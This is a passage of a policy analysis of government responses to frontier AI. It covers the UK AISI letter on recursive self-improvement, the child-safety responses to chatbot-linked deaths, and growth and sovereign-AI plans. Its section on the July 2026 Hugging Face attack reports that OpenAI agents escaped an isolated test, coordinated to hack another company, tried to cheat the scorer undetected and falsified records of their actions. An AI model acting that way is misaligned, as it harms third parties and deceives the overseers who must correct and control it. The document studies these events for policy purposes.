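4. At the same hearing he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair himself. It is to deal with the opportunities of AI as well as its safety.

The directors thought AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought recursive self-improvement much closer in recent months. They also warned, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, that signs of it might become visible only after it had started. If so, testing each model as it nears release could be too late for an institute whose mission is to minimise surprise.

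On oversight, they wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes this passage and their main conclusion. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham read out the uncertainty along with the warning, but his own phrase, a "dangerous tipping point", was more definite than anything in that conclusion.

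The letter supports Amodei's September warning, but not entirely independently. AISI can measure for itself how well a model hacks, but self-improvement would happen inside the companies, so AISI probably has to rely partly on what they disclose. De Zoete and Burnikell also pointed to warnings from AI companies. AISI stands to gain when ministers worry about AI, though it has less at stake than a company selling models, and the directors' hedging does not read like a bid for funds.

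Burnham's interest predated the letter. He had called the company heads the day before its date, and had been promoting AISI abroad since September. The previous week, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he believed AI tools had enabled, had taken government services offline. The government had also announced another £500 million in its Budget for a package that included testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The letter most likely gave Burnham an authoritative reason to say in public what he had come to believe, and shaped how he said it. Without it, he might have responded to the cyberattack by speaking only about hacking.

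The new committee could matter more than the speech, because it gives AISI a regular forum for its findings outside emergencies, which it lacked in 2025. Burnham also asked AISI to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, to prepare for the Manchester Compact he wants countries to agree in 2027. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but he did not announce any power to compel them. The institute therefore still depends on their goodwill and, after September, on the US government's.

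### The American institute's weaker line to the president

CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. CAISI's head resigned in July 2026, and by November the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It tests frontier models, including under the agreements it renegotiated in May, but it is part of a standards agency within the Commerce Department, several levels below the president.

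Other officials, especially Bessent, warned the White House about Mythos, and Trump's June order left the key decision about each model to the NSA. American leaders therefore did not need a large testing institute to start paying attention. No British minister is known to have responded to Mythos faster than Bessent and Vance.

The institutes may matter more for which risks leaders take up. Bessent was concerned about the banks, and the threshold in Trump's order covers only hacking. Burnham, who had a broader institute advising him, spoke about losing control of AI altogether. The two leaders also differ in many other ways, so the institutes can explain only part of this. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and CAISI would probably not have had much influence over a president who believed that, even with eight times the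 budget.

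## Accidents, misuse and other incidents

Officials can dismiss accidents and misuse as hype less easily than warnings and test results, because accidents and misuse have already happened, while the others concern harm that might happen. Many people who worry about frontier AI have expected a "warning shot", an incident short of catastrophe but bad enough to frighten governments into regulating AI. In July 2026 AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked another company, and OpenAI itself used that phrase. By early December the attack had led to a Senate hearing, federal subpoenas and a lawsuit by the state of California, but Congress had passed no law in response.

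### Which incidents should move a government

Birkland's work on focusing events and Kingdon's on policy windows together suggest that an incident is more likely to draw government attention if it is sudden, if its harm is visible and clearly caused by AI, and if someone with access to power takes up the incident with a proposal ready.

| Incident | Date | Harm | Cause | Who took it up | Response |
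|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicides linked to chatbots | 2025 | Deaths of teenagers | Conversations with chatbots, according to families' lawsuits | Parents, state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Federal inquiry, child-safety bills, later state lawsuits |
| Sexualised images made by Grok | Early 2026 | Over 3 million images, by one British MP's figure | The chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI | In Britain, MPs including Anneliese Dodds | A ministerial promise to enforce existing law |
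| Attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 | Break-in at a company, with some internal data and credentials exposed | OpenAI's agents, as OpenAI admitted | Members of Congress, attorneys general, the FTC, the European Commission | Hearing, bills, subpoenas, California's lawsuit, planned EU investigations |
| Attack on the UK Department for Work and Pensions | November 2026 | Government services offline | Unknown attacker, probably using AI tools, according to the prime minister | Andy Burnham, the prime minister | Reviews of cyber defences, more pressure for international AI safeguards |

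The attack on Hugging Face came closest to meeting all four conditions and led to the widest range of official activity. But the other cases suggest that the first and third conditions matter less than the theory implies. Officials learned of the chatbot deaths gradually, as one family after another went to court over many months, yet they still responded strongly.

In the British case, nobody had proved that AI enabled the attack. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, detected it on the night of Thursday 26 November. Pylas (2026), in *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*, reported that several services were still offline on Saturday, but pensions and benefits were paid as normal and there was no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal information. On Monday Burnham told MPs that AI tools appeared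 to have enabled the attack. The government has not named the tools or the attacker, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions against treating his assessment as a forensic finding.

Burnham did not wait for one. He ordered an urgent investigation, told the department to commission an expert review, and asked for a rapid assessment of cyber defences across government. He was already worried about AI, and a worried leader may need only a plausible link between an incident and the technology. A sceptical leader could have used the same facts to play AI down. The National Cyber Security Centre had noticed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it said AI had mainly made the attackers' work faster, cheaper and more persistent. It also said they were exploiting old weaknesses, which would make poor security as much to blame as AI.

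The fourth condition holds up best. In each case where officials did something substantial, the person or agency that took up the incident already had the power to act and something to propose. However, these four incidents are a biased test, because their fame comes partly from the attention they drew. Incidents that officials ignored would be more informative. One candidate is an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, which a security executive described to the US Senate in September. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, so there was nothing for the public to see.

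### Chatbot deaths and child safety

In August 2025 the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, claiming that ChatGPT discussed methods with him. Another lawsuit blamed Character.ai for a different teenager's death. Weeks after the Raine lawsuit, the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, ordered OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI, Character.ai and Snap to explain how their chatbots worked and how they protected children who used them, according to Jacobs in *FTC investigates OpenAI, Meta, Google over potential chatbot harm*.

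State attorneys general acted at about the same time. *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*, from the California Attorney General, announced a letter from Rob Bonta and 44 other attorneys general to 12 AI companies about sexually inappropriate conversations between chatbots and children. Most of these officials already enforced consumer law against technology firms, and Bonta was already suing Meta and TikTok for allegedly addicting young people. They could treat harm to children as part of their job without a theory of AI risk.

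Congress also had proposals ready. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes how a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills that month on online harms to children, including harms from chatbots. Some would have required companies to disclose more or check users' ages. The same month President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, but his adviser David Sacks said the administration would not target state laws that protect children online, where there had already been victims.

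These measures had almost nothing to do with frontier AI safety. For example, a rule that makes a chatbot check a user's age does not reduce the chance that an AI system escapes human control. Officials respond to an incident by asking what would have prevented it, which usually leads them to a narrow rule about the product involved.

British MPs ran into the same limit when they tried to argue from one kind of harm to another. In a Commons exchange of May 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that testing by AISI had not stopped Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach to testing AI models. The AI minister Kanishka Narayan replied that many of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. He had also told MPs that the Crime and Policing Act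 2026 gave ministers powers to bring unregulated chatbots under its rules on illegal content. His answers dealt with illegal images and did not move the government towards compulsory testing.

The official response to the chatbot deaths does not seem to have depended on earlier press coverage of the risk. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in six countries, including the United States and Britain. They used GPT-4o to identify the negative effects described in each article and sort them by type of risk. Social, economic and environmental risks got the most coverage, while risks from the way people interact with AI, the category closest to the chatbot cases, got much less. The sample leaves out most paywalled articles and ends before the Raine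 lawsuit. Still, it suggests that a few specific deaths can draw officials' attention to a risk that newspapers had mostly neglected.

Such incidents may help frontier safety indirectly. Thirty-six attorneys general opposed a federal ban on state AI laws in November 2025, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. They cited scams, self-harm and sexual role-play with children, but the states' right to regulate AI would also cover laws on frontier models. The inquiries also gave officials experience with the companies. Bonta spoke to Altman about the Raine case in September 2025 and said he was "encouraged", according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Fourteen months later he sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

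### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and accessed some internal data and several credentials. The company did not know whose system it was and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record.

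Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards and was testing how well the models could hack in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI thought they were trying to get the answers to the test.

OpenAI brought in investigators from METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI before METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them had worked together on the Hugging Face attack. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised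 me* (2026) of having expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately.

The investigators also corrected OpenAI's account of the motive. The agents had already worked out how to get the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat undetected. Some tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained disguised actions. The investigators examined activity only up to 13 July, so they could not rule out more successful tampering later.

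These findings made the incident much more relevant to frontier AI safety. In July it looked mainly like a failure to contain a hacking test. By the end of August there was evidence that AI agents had cooperated and hidden their actions, which is close to what researchers mean by loss of control. Officials got this evidence only because OpenAI chose to let the investigators in. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether a model's training encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

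Soon afterwards, on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) attributes this to a mistake by a testing partner, which had left the models connected to the internet. The second disclosure made it harder to treat the first as an isolated case.

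**Congress.** On 10 August, 19 House members asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule hearings with Altman and Amodei, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation on 10 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The Associated Press's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggested that lawmakers were also reacting to Coxon's resignation from Anthropic two days earlier. The summer recess and the wait for METR's findings probably contributed to this delay, but if the attack alone had been enough to move senators, some would probably have acted in July.

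Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that METR's president, Chris Painter, described the break-in as an offshoot of the agents' much more ambitious attempt to cheat. Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many such incidents, leaving policymakers unable to know how common they were.

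**California.** Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, in breach of a law against unfair competition, and that its testing is a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers a community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently. The state's more important demands are that a judge order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the state's claims or demands.

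California sued OpenAI despite the state's large economic stake in AI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it tied to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

**The FTC.** The commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, as part of a probe it began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages. In September, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests end up hacking someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC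 over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The subpoenas are the most forceful federal response so far, and the FTC issued them using powers it already had.

**The European Commission.** OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission sent formal requests for information in October and received the latest replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month or in January. The companies may argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research. The Commission could reply that the Act still requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce dangers that arise during development.

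California responded faster than the EU, even though the EU has a law written for frontier models and California relied on general laws about business conduct and public nuisance. California went to court within four months of OpenAI's announcement, while the Commission was still reading the companies' answers. A purpose-built law may still produce better evidence and larger fines, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

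### What was already under way

Work on several measures that look like responses to the attack had begun before it. The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on severe risks from advanced models, would require developers to plan for those risks, report incidents and accept outside audits. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, but it came out of a 269-page draft they had published on 4 June, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

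Another bill introduced on 23 July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make developers keep a way to shut down their most advanced systems. Its sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, cited the attack. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* notes that they also cited the administration's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June. Two days is very little time to write a bill and find a co-sponsor from the other party, so they probably started earlier and added the attack as a reason.

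The White House's plans for testing models before release also predated July. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* described officials discussing compulsory vetting in early May, after the alarm over Mythos. The voluntary framework the government finished in August came from Trump's June order. In Europe, the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, a date the AI Act had already set.

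The attack more clearly caused the Senate hearing, California's lawsuit and the Commission's requests for information, since all of them are about it or the similar incidents at Anthropic. It probably also caused the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill announced on 9 September that would have NIST write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors gave the attack as their example. The summer's incidents probably also contributed to the creation of a new AI safety caucus in the House, since its job is to investigate the causes when AI systems malfunction and advise Congress on how to respond. More than two dozen members joined it in November.

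What prompted the FTC's probe is less clear. Asianet Newsable's *AI Labs In Focus* describes it as building on the commission's earlier inquiry into chatbots and children. The commission has said only that the probe began in the summer, so it may have started before or after OpenAI's announcement. But the attack is almost certainly why the subpoenas cover agents that act without authorisation.

Legislators who already had proposals mostly used the attack as a new argument for them. Obernolte used it to ask for more resources for CAISI. After Anthropic's disclosure, Trahan said that safety could not run "on the honor system" and called for hearings on the bill she had written before either incident.

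### The limits of a warning shot

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) argued for regulation nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Policymakers had often treated autonomous hacking as a problem for the future, and companies had assured them that isolated test environments would contain dangerous models. The attack showed that AI could already hack autonomously and that containment could fail. OpenAI alone had chosen the test, its conditions and which safeguards to leave out, so Branch concluded that Congress should replace voluntary practices with enforceable standards.

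Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, told Hawley's hearing that such incidents "are our warning shots". The US response that autumn suggests that warning shots do not reliably bring regulation. The government did not start to impose binding rules, and on 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external safety reviews. The attack alone cannot explain the accord, because the companies had faced public calls for a slowdown as well as the incidents. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) quoted Trump's promise that day to "never stifle the growth" of the technology. By 4 December legislators still did not agree on what a federal law should contain, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing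 AI’s worst harms* (2026).

One explanation is that too few people were hurt. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm, and no member of the public lost money or medical care. Greg Jensen of the hedge fund Bridgewater thought it might take AI "killing people" before anyone tried to curb it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. Yet families had been blaming chatbots for deaths for over a year, and Congress had not passed a law about those deaths either. By the end of July 2026, the only AI bill passed by the Congress elected in 2024 was one against sharing deepfakes and other intimate images without consent, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. Eight days after OpenAI's announcement, a Senate committee postponed its AI bills because its members could not agree on them. It planned to work on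 children's online safety in September instead.

Congress passes so few laws on technology that state governments are a better place to measure how much an incident matters, and they have acted more on chatbot harms than on the attack. In June 2026, Florida brought the first state lawsuit against OpenAI over harm to users, citing two shootings and dangers to children (Action News Jax). By November at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT's effects on its users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which described only one state lawsuit over the attack, California's. The chatbot cases had a head start of almost a year, which explains some of the difference, but a case about injured children is also easier for an attorney general to explain to voters and a jury.

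People also disagreed about what had gone wrong. Bonta rejected "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and called the attack the predictable result of a culture at OpenAI that put growth before safety. On that view, the remedy is to hold the careless company responsible, and Hawley likewise proposed that companies should pay for any damage their systems cause. OpenAI's spokesman replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit singled out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. If the whole industry does face this challenge, that is a better argument for regulating all of it than the one in Bonta's lawsuit. When officials can blame an incident on one firm's negligence, a general law may seem less necessary, even if the causes are common to the industry.

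It is also too early to call the warning shot a failure. By early December, less than five months had passed since the attack, and Congress had spent part of that time in recess or campaigning. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents and to require audits when AI systems help to build new models. If the next Congress passes a similar bill, the attack will be part of the reason, along with the change of majority and the fact that a bill was already in draft. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain, since Trump will still be president.

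Cotra doubts that there will be time to wait for a clearer signal. The agents in July were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. More capable agents could hide their actions better, and companies could fix the visible symptoms without solving the problem, so the next serious incident might be harder to notice. Her forecast that agents could secretly maintain themselves inside an AI company within about six months is much more speculative, but the point about detection does not depend on it. California says in its complaint that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of those cases drew far less attention than the Hugging Face incident. Mandatory incident reporting, one of the leading proposals before Congress, would at least require companies to tell officials about such cases.

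## The promise of growth and national capacity

Alarm about frontier AI usually follows an event, such as the release of a startling model, a warning or an attack. Governments' interest in AI as a source of growth depends less on such events, because they hope AI will fix a weak economy, and every disappointing set of economic figures renews their concern about growth. In 2025 this interest dominated AI policy in London, Brussels and Washington, and it continued through the renewed alarm of 2026.

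### Why growth holds attention

The British government elected in July 2024 wanted the highest sustained growth in the G7. Soon after the election, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked the entrepreneur Matt Clifford how to build a competitive AI industry and spread the use of AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published his answer, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, in January 2025. Clifford wrote that it was hard to imagine how the government would meet its growth goal without embracing AI. Ministers who accept this argument have a reason to think about AI whenever growth is weak.

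AI investment also gives ministers specific places and figures to announce. Clifford proposed "AI Growth Zones", areas where data centres would get faster planning approval and power connections. A year later, DSIT's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), credited five zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. That is almost £1.9 million of investment per job, so data centres seem better at producing large investment figures than jobs. A single zone can also make news when ministers choose it, when construction starts and when it opens. A testing institute's success is harder to publicise, because it means that a disaster did not happen.

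Governments can announce projects long before they deliver them. City AM's *'Ambition and delivery are not aligned'* reported that only one of the four zones announced by then had begun preparing the ground, and that developers routinely waited eight to ten years for a grid connection. Ministers get press coverage when they announce a project, though the delay may eventually embarrass them.

Private companies pay for most AI investment. The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI-related contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A government can therefore associate itself with far more investment than it funds.

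Growth also has more officials working on it. Every national government has finance and business ministries whose job is to promote growth, whereas frontier safety often belongs to one small institute or to nobody. Clifford wanted all regulators to report each year on how they had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth, but did not propose a matching report on severe risks. In January 2026 the government said regulators would start publishing the growth reports.

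This steadiness is found mostly in departments, and leaders' interest in AI's promise can disappear too. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counted 24 AI commitments at the 2018 G7 summit and only two at the next four summits combined. Officials kept writing AI strategies in those years while their leaders dealt with other things, much as the theory of parallel and serial processing predicts.

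### The growth plans of 2025

Britain's plan was the first of several that year. The European Commission published its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) in April, G7 leaders then issued their statement on AI for prosperity, and the White House released its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in July.

Clifford made the clearest argument for acting quickly, calling investment in AI an "asymmetric bet". If progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from today's models and from better infrastructure and skills. If progress continued, countries with a stake in advanced AI would shape the future, and the rest would live with decisions made elsewhere. Clifford concluded that investing too little was much riskier than investing too much. The argument is sensible but incomplete, because the only risk of investing too much that it includes is wasted money and effort, and it leaves out the possibility that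 the technology itself causes severe harm. Schiff found a similar emphasis in American strategy documents from 2016 to 2020.

The European Commission had larger plans. It already had 13 "AI Factories" under way, which give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers with up to 25,000 advanced AI processors. It now proposed up to five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 processors each, and hoped to raise €20 billion for them as part of a €200 billion investment drive. The Commission was trying to build very powerful AI, and it justified the scale of the gigafactories by predicting that the next generation of frontier models would bring a leap towards AI that matched human capabilities.

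The White House thought that the United States already had good enough models and that large, established organisations were too slow to use them. It wanted a "try-first" culture across American industry, with places where companies could test AI under lighter rules.

All three plans treated some regulation as an obstacle. Clifford suggested that if regulators proved too cautious, a central body could override their rules and license trials of AI products. The White House told agencies to find and repeal rules that hindered AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to send federal money. It also ordered a review of investigations the Federal Trade Commission had begun under President Biden, to make sure they did not burden AI innovation. Fifteen months later, the commission sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic under the same president who had ordered that review. A government's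 preference for light regulation can therefore weaken quite quickly after an incident.

The EU had the most regulation to remove. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, as Shamir and Khullar noted. That April it still called the safety and quality required under the AI Act "a selling point for European providers" and promised only to help companies comply, starting with an advice service. By November it was proposing to change the Act. The Council of the EU gave the changes final approval on 29 June 2026, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026), and stand-alone "high-risk" systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply.

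This retreat had a limited effect on frontier AI safety, because the Act's "high-risk" category mainly covers sensitive uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, rather than the most capable models. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule in August 2026. The amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and banned some AI-generated sexual deepfakes.

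The plans still covered safety, but mostly justified it as a way to get more out of AI. The White House admitted that experts often cannot explain why a frontier model produces a particular output. It called for a research programme on understanding and controlling such models, arguing that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Clifford recommended more money for AISI and said the government must quickly make clear how it would regulate frontier models. AISI received £240 million in the 2025 spending review, but a year after Clifford's plan Britain still had no law on frontier models.

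The G7 (2025) statement concentrated on helping small businesses and public services adopt AI and on finding the energy to run it. Kirton counted 21 commitments dealing with risks among the G7's 24 on AI in 2018, but only 8 among 47 in 2025. Canada hosted both summits and Donald Trump was the US president at both, so neither the host nor the American president can easily explain the change.

The 2018 commitments about risk mostly concerned privacy, bias and skills, so their decline does not measure interest in frontier AI safety. Kirton also gives the split only for those two years, so the comparison leaves out the alarm of 2023. Still, the number of commitments about risk fell by more than half while the total almost doubled.

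### Sovereign AI

The plans also pursued sovereign AI, meaning a state's own control over the computing power, data, models and skills behind the AI it uses. Governments wanted this partly for economic reasons and partly because they feared depending on others. Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with national champions at the frontier. He argued that those who build the technology will decide what values it reflects and how safe it is. The European Commission argued that the pandemic and recent geopolitical events had shown that Europe needed secure supplies of critical technology.

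Computing power is the easiest part of sovereignty to count. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Stanford HAI counts the large AI supercomputers that states own alone or with companies. In Europe and Central Asia, the number rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025. North America reached 41, nearly seven times its 2018 figure, and China had 85. Other regions had far fewer, with 8 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 3 in the Middle East and North Africa, and 2 in South Asia.

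Much of Europe's increase came from EuroHPC, a joint supercomputing programme the EU launched in 2018. Supercomputers take years to fund and build, so governments decided to build some of the machines counted in 2025 well before that year's shift towards growth, and probably before ChatGPT. This is some of the best evidence that governments' interest in national capacity lasts longer than their alarm about AI's risks.

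The count is a weaker measure of power. Small and very large machines count equally, and Stanford HAI calls the count a proxy for high-end computing capacity rather than a full measure. Europe's 44 clusters also belong to many governments, and private companies own most of the world's large-scale AI computing.

Much of what governments call sovereign also relies on American companies. Nvidia builds "AI factories" with local telecoms firms, and OpenAI has infrastructure partnerships in countries including Britain, India, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. Clifford acknowledged limits to independence. He expected the British state to own or allocate only the smallest part of the national supply of computing power, and thought this part would be most useful for research and for keeping critical services running if the market failed.

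Two events in 2026 gave other governments stronger reasons to worry about depending on American models. In June a US export directive led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for everyone, and in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold theirs from AISI. More supercomputers would not have helped much in either case, because Britain and its neighbours lacked access to the models. Replacing them would require a company at the frontier, which is far harder to create than a data centre.

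### What AI has added to growth so far

The productivity gains that governments hope for have yet to arrive. Clifford's plan included an estimate that adopting AI could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030. In October 2025, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said the gains had not yet appeared, according to Carrier Management (2025). They had still not arrived nine months later, when Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) described heavy spending on chips, servers and data centres as a boost to demand.

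Countries that make AI hardware have already benefited. Axios reported that South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, the top exporters, beat the IMF's growth forecasts for the first quarter of 2026 by an average of 4.4 percentage points. The rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points. South Korea grew at an annualised rate of 7.5%, mainly because of semiconductor exports. A single quarter can mislead, but AI's contribution to growth already appears in these countries' national accounts.

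Elsewhere, governments are responding mostly to investment and forecasts. Building a data centre adds to demand straight away, whereas higher productivity depends on many organisations changing how they work. Forecasts for 2030 also can't be checked against results until then. This helps explain why the wait for higher productivity has not yet reduced official enthusiasm. Countries that neither make chips nor attract data centres have less reason for enthusiasm. The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, warned in August 2026 that the risk of falling behind on AI was greater in the developing world, according to Outlook Business' *Global economy in tug of war between oil shock and AI boom*.

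Financial officials, by contrast, worry that investors have paid too much for profits that may never arrive. In October 2025 Gourinchas also compared the boom with the internet bubble of the late 1990s. Reuters' *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis* (2025) reports that he thought a similar crash was possible but unlikely to bring down the whole economy. This was partly because AI-related investment had grown by less than 0.4% of US GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2% between 1995 and 2000, according to Carrier Management. He still saw some danger that a fall in AI shares would frighten investors into selling other assets.

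Georgieva was more worried by June 2026. She called a burst AI bubble "low probability, very high impact", as Stan reported, in the same week that she warned about models like Mythos. A bust is more likely if AI earns less than investors expect, while an attack on the banks is more dangerous if AI is as capable as its makers say. These conditions are nearly opposite, but both can hold, because a model can be very good at hacking without making enough money to justify its cost.

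If the AI boom ended in a crash, government attention to AI's promise would probably fall faster than any warning has made it fall. Attention to the dangers might fall as well, since many officials would take the crash as proof that the technology was overrated, even if the models had not changed. For now, the boom makes officials more cautious about regulating. So much depends on investors' confidence that officials are unlikely to welcome a rule that might weaken it.

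### Why interest in safety fell in 2025

Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit, was also much less interested in regulation two years later. A Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint quoted him saying that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", since companies were cooperating well with AISI's researchers. The columnist called this a U-turn because Sunak had once wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation. He had also become an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, though he had pledged the pay to charity.

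The change is real but smaller than it looks, because Sunak was partly defending his own policy. His government created a testing institute in 2023 and left regulation to existing bodies. Near the end of its term, however, it seemed to be moving towards a law. Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) mentions widespread rumours that it planned to legislate on AI safety, most likely for frontier models. Sunak had been out of office for over a year by the time of the interview, so his views illustrate the wider shift but cannot have caused it.

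The columnist attributed that shift to stagnant economies and a lack of clear evidence of widespread harm. Others have pointed to new governments, competing crises and international rivalry. The timing of events in Britain, the EU and the United States makes some of these explanations more convincing than others.

A change of government explains the shift in attention from risk to growth well in the United States, where Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety within days of taking office. It explains the shift poorly in Britain, where Labour's victory would be expected to increase interest in regulation, because Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and the Conservatives had not passed any. The EU kept the same Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, who quoted the warning about extinction in September 2023 and announced the €200 billion investment drive 17 months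 later.

About a third of the commitments G7 leaders made at their June 2025 summit were about AI, even though they also had wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, trade, and energy to discuss. These other issues therefore did not simply crowd out AI as a topic.

**Rivalry.** All three plans describe a race. The White House plan opens by saying that the country is competing for "global dominance" in AI (reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025). Kyle feared that Britain would fall behind the United States and China. Rivalry made growth seem urgent, so the two motives are hard to separate. But Kyle commissioned the British plan in 2024, before Trump won the election, so American pressure cannot have started Britain's turn toward growth.

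Frontier AI had caused no catastrophe by 2025, which probably made it easier for governments to postpone laws. But governments were alarmed in 2023, when it had caused none either, and officials became alarmed again in April 2026, before Mythos had hurt anybody. The absence of harm therefore explains a gradual loss of interest better than a sudden shift.

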